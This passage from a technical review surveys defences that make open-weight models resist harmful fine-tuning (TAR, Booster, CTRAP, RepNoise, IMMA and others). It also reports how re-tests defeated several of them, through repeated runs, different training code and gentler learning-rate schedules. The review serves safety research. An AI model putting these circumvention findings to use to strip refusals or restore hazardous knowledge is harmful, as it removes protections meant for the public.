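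In each round, a few-shot learner adapts the network to a task whose classes include both kinds. The outer loop then measures the adapted network on fresh images and changes the starting parameters θ to minimise

L_permitted(θ′) − L_restricted(θ′)

where θ′ is the adapted parameters. The permitted term also comes after adaptation, unlike in SOPHON, so for permitted classes the method is still MAML in its original direction.

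The restricted classes formed natural groups, such as devices or birds. Zheng and colleagues measured success by the drop ratio, which is the accuracy lost on restricted classes divided by the accuracy lost on permitted ones. They calculated it at the point in training where the accuracy lost on permitted classes was closest to two percentage points, so a ratio of 5 means that restricted classes lost about ten points. In one example, accuracy on devices fell from 92% to 66%, while accuracy on birds fell from 84% to 81% and on dogs from 91% to 89%.

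They compared the method with two simpler ones. One only raises the loss on restricted classes, and the other uses the full objective but skips the simulated learner. Two of the few-shot learners, prototypical networks and MetaOptNet, work on an ordinary image classifier. The others adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by fine-tuning it, learning a text prompt (CoOp) or adding a small adapter (Tip-Adapter). The ratios are averages over nine groups of classes, with five examples per class.

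| Learner and images | Restricted loss only | No simulated learner | Learning to Obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks, ImageNet | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| MetaOptNet, ImageNet | 1.94 | 10.11 | 13.40 |
| CLIP fine-tuning, ImageNet | 2.80 | 2.32 | 7.65 |
| CoOp, ImageNet | 1.19 | 2.73 | 4.58 |
| Tip-Adapter, ImageNet | 2.16 | 2.75 | 5.86 |
| CLIP fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 | 1.48 | 6.57 | 11.99 |
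| CoOp, CIFAR-100 | 1.80 | 6.15 | 6.73 |
| Tip-Adapter, CIFAR-100 | 2.08 | 4.43 | 10.16 |

The middle column helps show how much meta-learning contributes. Rehearsing the learner more than tripled the ratio for CLIP fine-tuning on ImageNet, but it added little for prototypical networks or for CoOp on CIFAR-100. The averages also obscure failures such as one group of classes with prototypical networks, where the ratio was 0.05 because the permitted classes lost far more than the restricted ones.

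The effect is also much milder than SOPHON's. Excluding MetaOptNet, permitted classes always lost less than two points, and the average ratios imply that restricted classes lost roughly 5 to 24 points. A device classifier with 66% accuracy is still usable.

Giving the attacker more data or training time removed a good part of the protection. When Zheng and colleagues provided 20 examples per class for one group of ImageNet classes, the ratio fell from 9.93 to 2.82 for CLIP fine-tuning, from 6.15 to 2.32 for CoOp and from 5.92 to 3.76 for Tip-Adapter. Training four times as long had a similar effect. Changing the adaptation method had less effect. A network whose protective training had simulated Tip-Adapter still had a ratio of 4.16 against CLIP fine-tuning and 7.75 against CoOp.

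The method did far better than selective synaptic dampening, an unlearning technique that weakens the parameters most important to the unwanted classes. With five examples per class on CIFAR-100, dampening's average ratios were between 1.07 and 1.17, so it harmed all classes about equally. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it needs more data, and its ratios rose to between 2.98 and 4.57 with 20 examples.

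They also tried to block single attributes of faces, such as hair colour. The eleven ratios ran from 0.08 for grey hair to 31.64 for pale skin. Their average is 6.6, but the paper prints 8.04, which is their sum divided by nine. Blond hair was hard to block without also blocking brown hair, because a network uses similar features for similar attributes.

### Immunising an image generator

Developers can also train an image generator further to erase a concept, such as an artist's style. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) tested the effect of retraining such a model on pictures of the erased concept. The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public text-to-image model, and erased ten kinds of object one at a time. After erasure, an image classifier recognised the object in 1.3% of the pictures the model made when asked for it. Three passes of LoRA fine-tuning raised that rate to 45.5%.

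IMMA tries to prevent the recovery by "immunising" the erased model before release. Each round has two steps:

1. Take one gradient step of the attacker's fine-tuning method on some pictures of the concept.
2. Change the model's parameters in the direction that raises the attacker's loss on other pictures of the same concept.

Unlike MAML, IMMA carries the adapted parameters into the next round. The simulated attacker can then make progress across rounds, which approximates a whole attack better than a single step does. When Zheng and Yeh did not carry the parameters over, the finished model could relearn the concept. When they left out the simulated attacker and only raised the loss, they ruined the model for other concepts as well. Immunisation changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text prompt influences the picture.

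After immunisation, the same LoRA fine-tuning brought the erased object back in only 2.2% of pictures. But immunisation also lowered accuracy on the nine other objects from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and to 25.5% in the model immunised against garbage trucks. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation. The objective probably contributes to the drop, because it has no term for preserving other concepts.

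Protection was weaker for nudity than for objects. After fine-tuning on unsafe images, the erased model produced 60% less detected nudity than the original Stable Diffusion. With immunisation, the reduction was 80%.

Zheng and Yeh also tested whether immunisation could stop a model from learning a particular new object from four to six photographs. They measured how much it reduced the similarity between the generated pictures and the real object, as a percentage of the similarity without immunisation. On one measure, based on an image model called DINO, the average reduction was 36.6% for Textual Inversion, which only learns a new word for the object, 27.7% for a LoRA version of DreamBooth, and 12.0% for DreamBooth itself, which changes more of the network. For two of the ten objects, a chair and a lighthouse, the immunised model imitated the object better than the unprotected one did. Zheng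 and Yeh provide only sample pictures, without scores, for attacks that used a different method from the one IMMA had rehearsed, so these tests are weak evidence that the protection carries over to other methods.

Later researchers used IMMA as a comparison for spectral deformation, a defence derived from optimisation theory.

### Making relearning damage related concepts

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* that an unlearned model keeps harmless concepts related to the removed one. For example, a model that has unlearned nudity still retains the concept of skin, which makes nudity easier to relearn. They wanted these related concepts to degrade if anyone retrained the model on the removed one.

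Their method adds a term to an existing unlearning loss. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the removed concept, giving parameters θ′, and the outer loop changes θ to minimise

−L(θ′; removed) − ζ[L(θ′; kept) − L(θ; kept)]

The first part makes the attacker's fine-tuning end with a high loss on the removed concept. The bracket measures how much that fine-tuning raised the loss on kept concepts. Training minimises the negative of the bracket, so it favours models that the attack damages. The number ζ sets the weight of this damage.

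For one small inner step of size τ, this is approximately

−L(θ; removed) + τ|g|² + τζ(g · h)

where g is the gradient of the loss on the removed concept and h is the gradient on the kept ones, both at θ. Making |g|² small slows relearning, because fine-tuning moves the parameters in proportion to g. Making the dot product g · h negative sets the trap. A step of −τg changes the loss on kept concepts by about −τ(g · h), so if the dot product is −2 and τ is 0.01, that loss rises by 0.02.

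Gao and colleagues added the term to six versions of unlearning on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nudity as the removed concept. The table gives the percentage of generated images in which a detector found nudity, before fine-tuning and after 50 and 300 steps on images from several harmful prompts. The first column names the unlearning methods. For the original model, the detector found nudity in 97.2% of images.

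| Method | Unlearned: before | 50 steps | 300 steps | Meta-unlearned: before | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.3 | 19.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 26.1 |
| ESD-u-3 | 3.5 | 26.8 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 26.8 |
| ESD-f-3 | 6.3 | 32.4 | 55.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 33.1 |
| SDD | 1.4 | 33.1 | 54.2 | 0.0 | 20.4 | 48.6 |
| UCE | 16.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 1.4 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| RECE | 4.9 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 13.4 |

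After 50 steps the meta-unlearned models averaged 11%, compared with 27% for the others. After 300 steps the averages were 29% and 40%. The meta-unlearned models relearned more slowly in every row, but they did continue to relearn, and their advantage shrank as the attack went on. Some of that advantage existed before any fine-tuning, because the extra term also lowered the initial scores.

Unlike IMMA, the method did little harm to ordinary pictures. On a standard measure of image quality, four of the six models got slightly worse and two got better. Fine-tuning on harmless images did not trigger the damage. It also brought back less nudity than in the plain unlearned models, with nudity scores of 3–8% after 300 steps, compared with 6–27%.

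There is less evidence for the trap itself than for slower relearning. Gao and colleagues show one model's pictures of a woman during the first 12 steps of retraining on nudity. After one step, the picture had no human features, as intended. With more training, the pictures improved again, though their quality stayed low. The fine-tuning that damaged the related concept had begun to repair it, which may partly explain why nudity also returned.

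The tests on SDXL, a larger generator, consist of sample pictures. After 100 steps of retraining, the ordinary unlearned models could draw SpongeBob and Snoopy again, but the meta-unlearned ones could not. These pictures are weak evidence about a longer attack, because scores on the smaller model kept rising after 100 steps for several unlearning methods. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was no longer a leading model even in 2024, and Gao and colleagues produced their fine-tuning images with a newer one, FLUX.1.

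## Defenders' own tests on language models

A language model with eight billion parameters is about 150 times the size of SOPHON's main image classifier, so simulating an attack on it takes far more memory and computation. Its developer also has to preserve many abilities, not just performance on one classification task. Researchers have still applied the approach to language models, usually with short simulated attacks and approximations that require less computation.

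### The look-ahead loss

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, survey fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and give one general formula for those that simulate an attacker:

L_defence(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; harmful data)

L_align is the ordinary alignment loss, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. SimAttack fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for one or more steps, and θ′ is the result. R is a penalty that depends on how the attacked copy behaves, and λ sets its weight. The simulated attack is the inner loop, and minimising the whole expression is the outer loop.

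An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and competent, so a defender can try to prevent either. If R is low when the attacked copy still refuses, or still predicts harmful text badly, training favours models that stay harmless. Zloczower and colleagues call this "anchoring". If R is low when the attacked copy has lost its general ability, training favours models that break under attack. They call this "self-destruction". Despite their name, the "self-destructing models" of Henderson and colleagues count as anchoring, because their penalty depends only on performance on the blocked task.

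Other defences in the survey do not simulate an attack. Vaccine trains a model to refuse while disturbing its activations, and RepNoise pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise. Both appear below as comparisons.

### Blocking one task in a small model

Henderson and colleagues use the term "task blocking" for their aim of making a model no better than a random one as a starting point for a chosen task. They distinguish two costs to the adversary. The cost in data is the measure described earlier, which they average over several sample sizes. The cost in computation matters when the adversary has plenty of data:

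saving = C(random parameters, p) − C(released model, p)

C is the computation needed to reach performance p. If an adversary needs 10,000 steps from scratch but only 1,000 from the released model, starting from the model saves 9,000 steps. Successful blocking would reduce the saving to zero. The experiment measured only how much data the adversary needed.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), is the two-loop procedure described earlier. The outer loop raises the simulated attacker's average loss on the blocked task, measured on examples the attacker did not train on.

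With only two possible answers, a model can have a high loss and still let an attacker recover the right answer. If it assigns the right answer a probability of 0.01 every time, its loss is 4.6, but an attacker who swaps the two outputs has a loss of 0.01. Henderson and colleagues let the simulated attacker apply the best linear correction to its predictions before they measured the loss, so the defender gains nothing from a model that is always wrong. The defender does best when the model gives both answers equal probability, for a loss of about 0.69. In the experiment, this correction improved the blocking slightly.

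The test used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and the biographies described earlier. Identifying profession was the desired task, and identifying gender was the blocked one. In the original biographies, a network with random parameters could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples, so pretraining offered almost no advantage for a defence to remove. Replacing the pronouns with neutral ones made gender harder to identify and pretraining more useful.

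After 50,000 steps of MLAC training, the researchers attacked the model with small training samples of several sizes. For each size, the attacker had 50 trials to find the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and layers to freeze. The attacker could judge those settings on the entire evaluation set, which a real attacker with little data could not do. The researchers repeated the search six times with different samples and random seeds.

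At every sample size, the attacker did about as well with the MLAC model as with random parameters. Adversarial censoring, an older method that raises the loss on the blocked task without simulating fine-tuning, had no apparent effect on the attacker's final performance. For MLAC, simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough for near-random results, although the real attacks could last up to 1,000 steps.

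This is good evidence that the simulated attack mattered, but the setting was easy for the defender because a very small model learns comparatively little in pretraining, which leaves less for a defence to suppress. The blocked model learned to identify professions from fewer examples than the original BERT-tiny, but MLAC training had included that task. Henderson and colleagues left other harmless tasks, larger models and stronger attacks to later work.

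### How TAR simulates an attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* applied the idea to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), minimises

λ_TR × average of L_TR(θ′) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

over a range of simulated attacks. L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, measured on the attacked copy, and L_retain protects general ability.

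Training has two phases. For hazardous knowledge, the developers first add an ordinary safeguard that is easy to remove. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token and pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards those vectors. The second phase makes the safeguard resistant to fine-tuning. In biology, each simulated attack was 64 steps of full fine-tuning. The six versions of the attack combined three sources of training text with two learning rates. Some used only biology text, while others began with harmless text and then switched to biology text.

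MLAC's penalty on the attacker's loss did not work well here. That loss has no upper limit, and training diverged under many settings. Capping the loss helped, but the model then learned to give the attacker a very high loss in the first few steps and a low one later. An average over steps can hide this. Losses of 40, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as a steady 11.5, although the attack has succeeded by the second step.

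TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is greatest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. At that point the attacker's loss is also 11.76, whatever the next token turns out to be. Because entropy has a ceiling, a huge value at one step can't make up for low values at the others. By the end of training, entropy was close to its maximum at every step of the simulated attacks. SOPHON's alternative loss similarly pushed an image classifier towards giving every class the same probability.

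Random tokens are a poor response to a harmful request, because the developer wants a clear refusal. For refusals, TAR therefore uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss for training a model to prefer one answer to another:

L_TR = −log σ(β[Δ_refusal − Δ_harmful])

Each Δ is the log-probability that the attacked copy gives to an answer, minus the log-probability that the original model gave it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between the two Δs into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. If the two Δs are equal, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as the refusal's Δ rises above the harmful answer's, so training favours starting parameters that preserve the preference for refusing through harmful fine-tuning.

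L_retain also has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss, computed here on harmless text. The other part is the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and its activations at the start of this phase. Penalizing this distance keeps the model's internal processing of ordinary text from changing much.

Full MAML would be too expensive with eight billion parameters and 64 inner steps. The developers saved memory and time in four ways:

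- They used the first-order approximation, as SOPHON's developers did.
- They treated one 64-step attack as several attacks of different lengths, measuring the tamper-resistance loss at intervals along it, such as every four steps.
- They added up the gradients from those points one at a time, so the computer never had to hold the records of all the calculations at once.
- They moved the outer loop's optimiser data out of the graphics chips' memory while the simulated attack ran.

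Training ran on eight Nvidia A100 chips, with 750 outer steps for hazardous knowledge and 100 for refusals.

### TAR's original results

The developers attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and training text, and used both full fine-tuning and LoRA. They ran each attack three times with different random seeds, normally for 500 steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with general ability measured on MMLU subjects unrelated to the restricted one. The last column is the average over all the attacks.

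| Subject and model | General ability | Hazardous questions, before attack | Hazardous questions, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology, LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry, no defence | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry, LLMU | 67.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
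| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity, LLMU | 66.1 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Fine-tuning brought back most of what the two unlearning methods had suppressed, but accuracy with TAR stayed much closer to the 25% expected from guessing. With the initial safeguard but not the second phase, biology accuracy rose from 27.3% to 61.6% under attack. Leaving out the initial safeguard barely changed accuracy after an attack, but the model answered 47.3% of the biology questions correctly before any attack.

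TAR's protection lowered general ability by 12.6 percentage points in the biology model, 11.7 in the chemistry model and 7.5 in the cybersecurity model. The average drop of 10.6 points is a relative loss of about 16%, more than the 10% loss at which Hossain and colleagues stop counting an attack as successful, although they measure it on a different test. Developers can choose weaker protection to keep more general ability. When the researchers reduced λ_TR from 4 to 1 in the biology model, general ability rose to 62.5%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions after attack also rose, to 39.9%.

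The average over attacks also favours the defender, because a real attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that nearly all the attacks left accuracy close to guessing, but protection was less consistent against LoRA and some learning rates that the training had not simulated. The 35.2% average in biology could therefore include a few attacks that recovered much higher accuracy.

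Protection depended on which attacks the defender had simulated in training. One type of attack, which used both harmless and biology text, had broken earlier versions of TAR. When training did not simulate this type, the attack raised biology accuracy to 58.7%, and accuracy averaged 44.9% over all 26 attacks. Simulating it reduced these figures to 29.7% and 35.2%. A defender can evidently repair a weakness after finding it, but a developer cannot do this for weights that are already public. Some of the 26 attacks had also influenced TAR's design, so they were not an entirely independent test.

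The simulated attacks protected against longer real ones. In one 1,000-step attack on biology, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, equivalent to a probability of less than 0.001 for the correct token. With LLMU, the attacker needed fewer than 20 steps to reach the range in which hazardous knowledge returned. Across simulated attacks of 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations kept the attacker's loss higher for more of the real attack.

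This resistance was consistent for only about 500 steps. After that, it depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. The developers missed this in the first release of the paper because a software fault made the test attacks reuse example orders from training. They also found hazardous text in the data meant to preserve general ability, so they cleaned the data and retrained the models. The results here are for the retrained versions.

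Models whose accuracy on hazardous questions stayed low under attack also did badly on other subjects afterwards, so in practice TAR has some features of self-destruction. The developers argue that it is up to the attacker to preserve general ability, but an ordinary user could also lose it if their training data accidentally included some restricted material. Fine-tuning on clearly unrelated text seems safe. After training on economics, the biology model's accuracy in that subject rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

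The results for refusals were much weaker. The researchers fine-tuned each model in five ways on 541 conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. They then measured the success rate of adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Conversation quality is the score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10.

| Model | Conversation quality | Prompts that succeeded before fine-tuning (%) | Prompts that succeeded after fine-tuning (%) |
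|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, RepNoise | 6.2 | 18.8 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, TAR | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |

TAR ended less than nine points below the ordinary model, and nearly two-thirds of the prompts still succeeded against it. It also started out more than twice as vulnerable as the ordinary model and was noticeably worse at conversation. The entropy loss may work better for restricting knowledge than the preference loss does for preserving refusals, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show this.

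The TAR researchers also adapted MLAC to Llama 3. In the biology tests, the model scored 49.1% on general ability, and its accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 31.2% before attack to an average of 50.6% afterward. MLAC's success with BERT-tiny thus did not carry over to a much larger model, though its inventors might have adapted it better.

### Booster's penalty on one harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, reduced the simulated attack to a single step. Their loss is

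f(θ) + λ[h(θ) − h(θ′)], where θ′ = θ − α∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖

Here f is the loss on examples of safe behaviour, and h is the loss on harmful answers. Dividing the gradient by its length makes the simulated step exactly α long. The bracket is the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss. A fall from 2.0 to 1.7 gives a penalty of 0.3λ, as does a fall from 5.0 to 4.7. Booster therefore penalises fast learning of harmful answers, whatever the starting loss. In the researchers' tests, the defended model began with a fairly low harmful loss, but this loss then fell slowly.

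For small α, the bracket is approximately α‖∇h(θ)‖, so training flattens the harmful loss around the released parameters. This is similar to the |g|² term in Gao and colleagues' meta-unlearning. The outer update uses

∇f(θ) + λ[∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′)]

which ignores how the direction of the simulated step depends on θ. This shortcut costs much less than in first-order MAML, because the omitted part is only of order α². Each update needs three gradients, and alignment took 1.86 hours compared with 0.54 hours for ordinary training.

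Booster is meant for fine-tuning services, where the provider controls the training settings. In the default test, a customer uploaded 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from SST2, a task of judging whether film reviews are positive. The provider fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them with LoRA. A moderation model then judged the fine-tuned model's responses to 1,000 unseen harmful requests. The percentage judged unsafe, called the harmful score, was 33.7% with ordinary alignment, 32.1% with RepNoise, 28.3% with Vaccine and 8.3% with Booster. Accuracy on film reviews was about 93% with all four.

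The advantage shrank as the customer supplied more data. The step counts in the table come from 20 passes over the data in batches of ten.

| Customer's examples | Harmful examples among them | Steps | Harmful score, ordinary alignment (%) | Harmful score, Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 |
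| 2,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 50.9 |

Booster delayed the attack, since its harmful score was 50.9% after 250 harmful examples, while ordinary alignment reached a similar level with somewhere between 100 and 150. The numbers of examples and steps rose together, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. The longest run, about 7,000 steps on general instructions, had one of the weakest results, with a harmful score of 36.7% for Booster and 40.7% for ordinary alignment.

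Under the default attack, Booster reduced the harmful scores of two newer models, from 64.3% to 11.2% for Gemma 2 9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2 7B. However, it was sensitive to α. An α of 0.01 gave a harmful score of 4.7%, but an α of 0.5 gave 72.4%, more than twice the 31.8% that Huang and colleagues measured with no simulated step. Fifty harmful examples were enough for the defender's simulation, but with 20 the score rose to 54.0%.

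These experiments provide little evidence about models with published weights. The provider chose a low learning rate and the number of passes, but someone with a copy of the model could change both and train only on harmful examples.

### Defences that make an attack damage the model

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, doubted that a defender could stop a capable model from learning harmful answers. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on 500 harmful examples. RepNoise protected one, and the other had undergone negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model away from harmful answers. Both resisted at first, but within about 400 steps their losses fell to roughly that of an unprotected model. They concluded that a defence should target the general ability that makes relearning possible.

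Their collapse trap, CTRAP, also simulates one harmful step, but has a different penalty:

R(θ′) = −average of log p("error" | preceding text; θ′)

The average is over ordinary conversations. R is close to zero if the attacked copy predicts the word "error" at every position, regardless of the preceding text. The alignment loss still applies to θ, so the released model should converse normally, but one harmful fine-tuning step of the simulated size should make it repeat a single word. Real fine-tuning steps are usually smaller, so the collapse should be gradual. In an example from the paper, the attacked model begins its answer with "There are no" and then repeats "error" indefinitely.

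The main test was to fine-tune Gemma 2 9B only on harmful examples, for 20 passes in batches of ten. The last four columns are harmful scores in per cent.

| Harmful examples | Steps | Ordinary alignment | NPO | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 400 | 22.6 | 13.9 | 16.4 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 600 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 47.1 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 800 | 58.2 | 50.1 | 60.8 | 7.2 |
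| 500 | 1,000 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 11.3 |

Booster gave no protection beyond 200 examples, so its success with mostly harmless data did not extend to purely harmful data. CTRAP did much better, although its harmful score began to rise in the two longest attacks. When harmful examples made up 5–25% of the customer's data, the average harmful score for Gemma was 2.1% with CTRAP and 16.2% with ordinary alignment. Across Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen2 and both kinds of attack, the average was 4.0% with CTRAP and 25.1% with ordinary alignment.

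Models trained with CTRAP could still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 40.7% with or without CTRAP, and accuracy in classifying film reviews and news differed by less than one percentage point. Training with CTRAP took 2.8 times as long as ordinary alignment. Like Booster, CTRAP needed careful tuning. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the chosen settings gave a harmful score of 2.2%, while other values of α or λ gave scores between 6.0% and 12.2%.

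A low harmful score doesn't show that the trap caused the protection, since a model that refuses and one that repeats "error" both count as harmless. The sample answer supports the collapse explanation, but the paper's account of its loss curves is less clear. Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises during a harmful attack, though by their definition it should fall as the model predicts "error" more often. Measuring the model's general ability directly throughout the attack would settle whether collapse caused the protection.

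SEAM and SDD are self-destruction defences that do not simulate an attacker. SEAM tries to make learning harmful answers damage general ability directly. Let g be the gradient of the harmful loss and c the gradient of the loss on harmless tasks. SEAM's training lowers

cos(g, c) = (g · c) / (‖g‖ ‖c‖)

towards −1, the value for two gradients that point in opposite directions. As in Gao and colleagues' meta-unlearning, a small step that lowers the harmful loss should then raise the harmless one. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and raises its harmful loss, so it combines self-destruction with anchoring.

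SDD's defense comes from its training data, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent, helpful text about something unrelated. An attacker who trains the model to give relevant harmful answers has to undo this habit, and undoing it is meant to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. The connection between the attack and the damage is looser than in SEAM, because nothing in SDD's training measures whether learning harmful answers causes the damage.

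SEAM's gradients oppose each other at the released parameters, but both change as an attacker trains the model away from them. Continued training could therefore reach parameters where further steps reduce both the harmful and the harmless loss. The pictures in Gao and colleagues' experiment partly recovered in a similar way. A test of self-destruction has to measure general ability throughout the attack, because a collapse after 100 steps gives little protection if the model is competent again after 1,000.

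### Simulated attacks and real ones

Every defence here that simulates an attacker simulates far fewer steps than the attacks in its own tests take. The step counts for TAR's refusal test, Booster and CTRAP are calculated from the number of examples, passes and batch size.

| Defence | Steps in each simulated attack | Steps in the defenders' tests |
|---|---|---|
| MLAC | 16 | up to 1,000 |
| TAR, hazardous knowledge | 64 | usually 500, with some runs of 1,000 |
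| TAR, refusals | 64 | about 170–340 |
| Booster | 1 | 1,000–7,000 |
| CTRAP | 1 | 200–1,000 |

The step counts are only a rough guide because steps differ in size. Booster's simulated step has a fixed length of 0.1, but its test attacks used a very small learning rate and could have needed several steps to move as far.

The defenders' results show that a short simulation can protect against a longer attack, since TAR simulated 64 steps and resisted for hundreds. But they give no reason to expect this protection to last indefinitely, because the look-ahead loss measures the model only up to θ′ and an attacker can keep training past that point. The harmful scores of Booster and CTRAP were already rising in the longest runs of their main tests. Other researchers later reached less favorable conclusions about TAR, as did Zloczower and colleagues about Booster, CTRAP and SDD.

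## Re-tests by other researchers

The researchers who built these defences also chose the attacks in the original tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of those attacks on RepNoise and TAR with small changes. Peter Henderson, who had led the work on self-destructing models, helped with these re-tests. Zloczower and colleagues ran one attack for longer against six other defences. Both groups found much less protection than the defenders had reported.

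### RepNoise in its developers' hands

RepNoise trains a model to keep its loss low on harmless text and high on harmful answers, while pushing its activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer. This is meant to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would otherwise reuse.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tested the method on Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned the model on harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset in which human annotators labelled each pair safe or unsafe. A classifier then scored the model's answers to 300 test questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table gives the range of scores across three learning rates.

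| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Vaccine | 0.05 | 0.28–0.72 | 0.73–0.76 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random parameters | 0.00 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.82–0.86 |

RepNoise hardly affected general ability, with MMLU accuracy falling from 46% to 45%, and the protected model could still learn harmless tasks.

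Rosati and colleagues reported that a higher learning rate raised the protected model's score to 0.74, the same as an undefended model's. With one random seed, the protection held for three passes over the data, but with another it failed during the first pass, at a learning rate used in the main test. They left averages over several seeds out of their main results because the method was so sensitive to the choice of seed.

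The protection also depended on the kind of harmful text. When the researchers trained the defence on BeaverTails and attacked it with toxic writing, the defended model scored 0.63–0.68 and the undefended model scored 0.40–0.74. At the lowest learning rate, the defended model was more harmful than the undefended one.

### Running the same attack again

RepNoise's test code presented the harmful examples in a fixed order and always picked the most probable next token, so running a test twice gave the same result. Qi and colleagues used the published model, code and data but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The original scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as undefended Llama 2.

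They did the same with TAR's biology model and three of its developers' attacks. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised accuracy on hazardous questions from about 25% to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs exceeded 60% with each attack. The original Llama 3 scored about 70%.

The difference matters because an attacker can discard failed runs. If an attack works in a fraction p of runs, the chance that at least one of n runs works is

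1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run independently has a 30% chance of working, at least one of five will work 83% of the time. A defence that an attacker can beat by repeating the attack five times makes the attack take about five times as much compute, which is not much when a single run takes little.

### Different code and a different schedule

Qi and colleagues next replaced the developers' training code with a widely used fine-tuning program from the company Hugging Face, but kept the same models, data and main settings. The RepNoise model then became as harmful as the undefended one, and did so more consistently. The attacks on TAR also became more reliable.

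A bug explains part of the change for RepNoise. During the simulated attacks, its developers' code computed the loss on the questions and on padding (filler tokens that make all examples the same length) as well as on the harmful answers. The model was therefore trained partly on tokens that don't help an attacker, which probably made the attack weaker than it appeared.

Qi and colleagues also found two faults in the data. About three-quarters of the test questions appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack, and the selection of harmful examples ignored conflicting labels on repeated questions. They kept this data for their main comparison so that their results would be comparable with the original results.

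One of the attacks that TAR's developers tested gave very uneven results and sometimes failed. Other researchers changed only the attack's learning-rate schedule, which determines how the step size rises and falls during training. With a schedule that began more gently, the attack recovered most of the model's accuracy on hazardous questions every time.

The loss curves suggest why. Under the developers' schedule, the first few gradients were very large and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large updates damaged the model. With smaller first steps, the loss fell smoothly to near zero, whereas it never dropped below 7 in one of the developers' own 1,000-step attacks.

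TAR may therefore have protected the model mainly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable. An attacker can compensate by adjusting the step size, as in the straight-line example, although the defender in that example made the steps too small and TAR seems to make them too large.

An ordinary change of schedule sped up the attack on TAR without any outer loop, although TAR had looked like the kind of slow-adapting model on which meta-learning might help an attacker.

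### Knowledge that was still there

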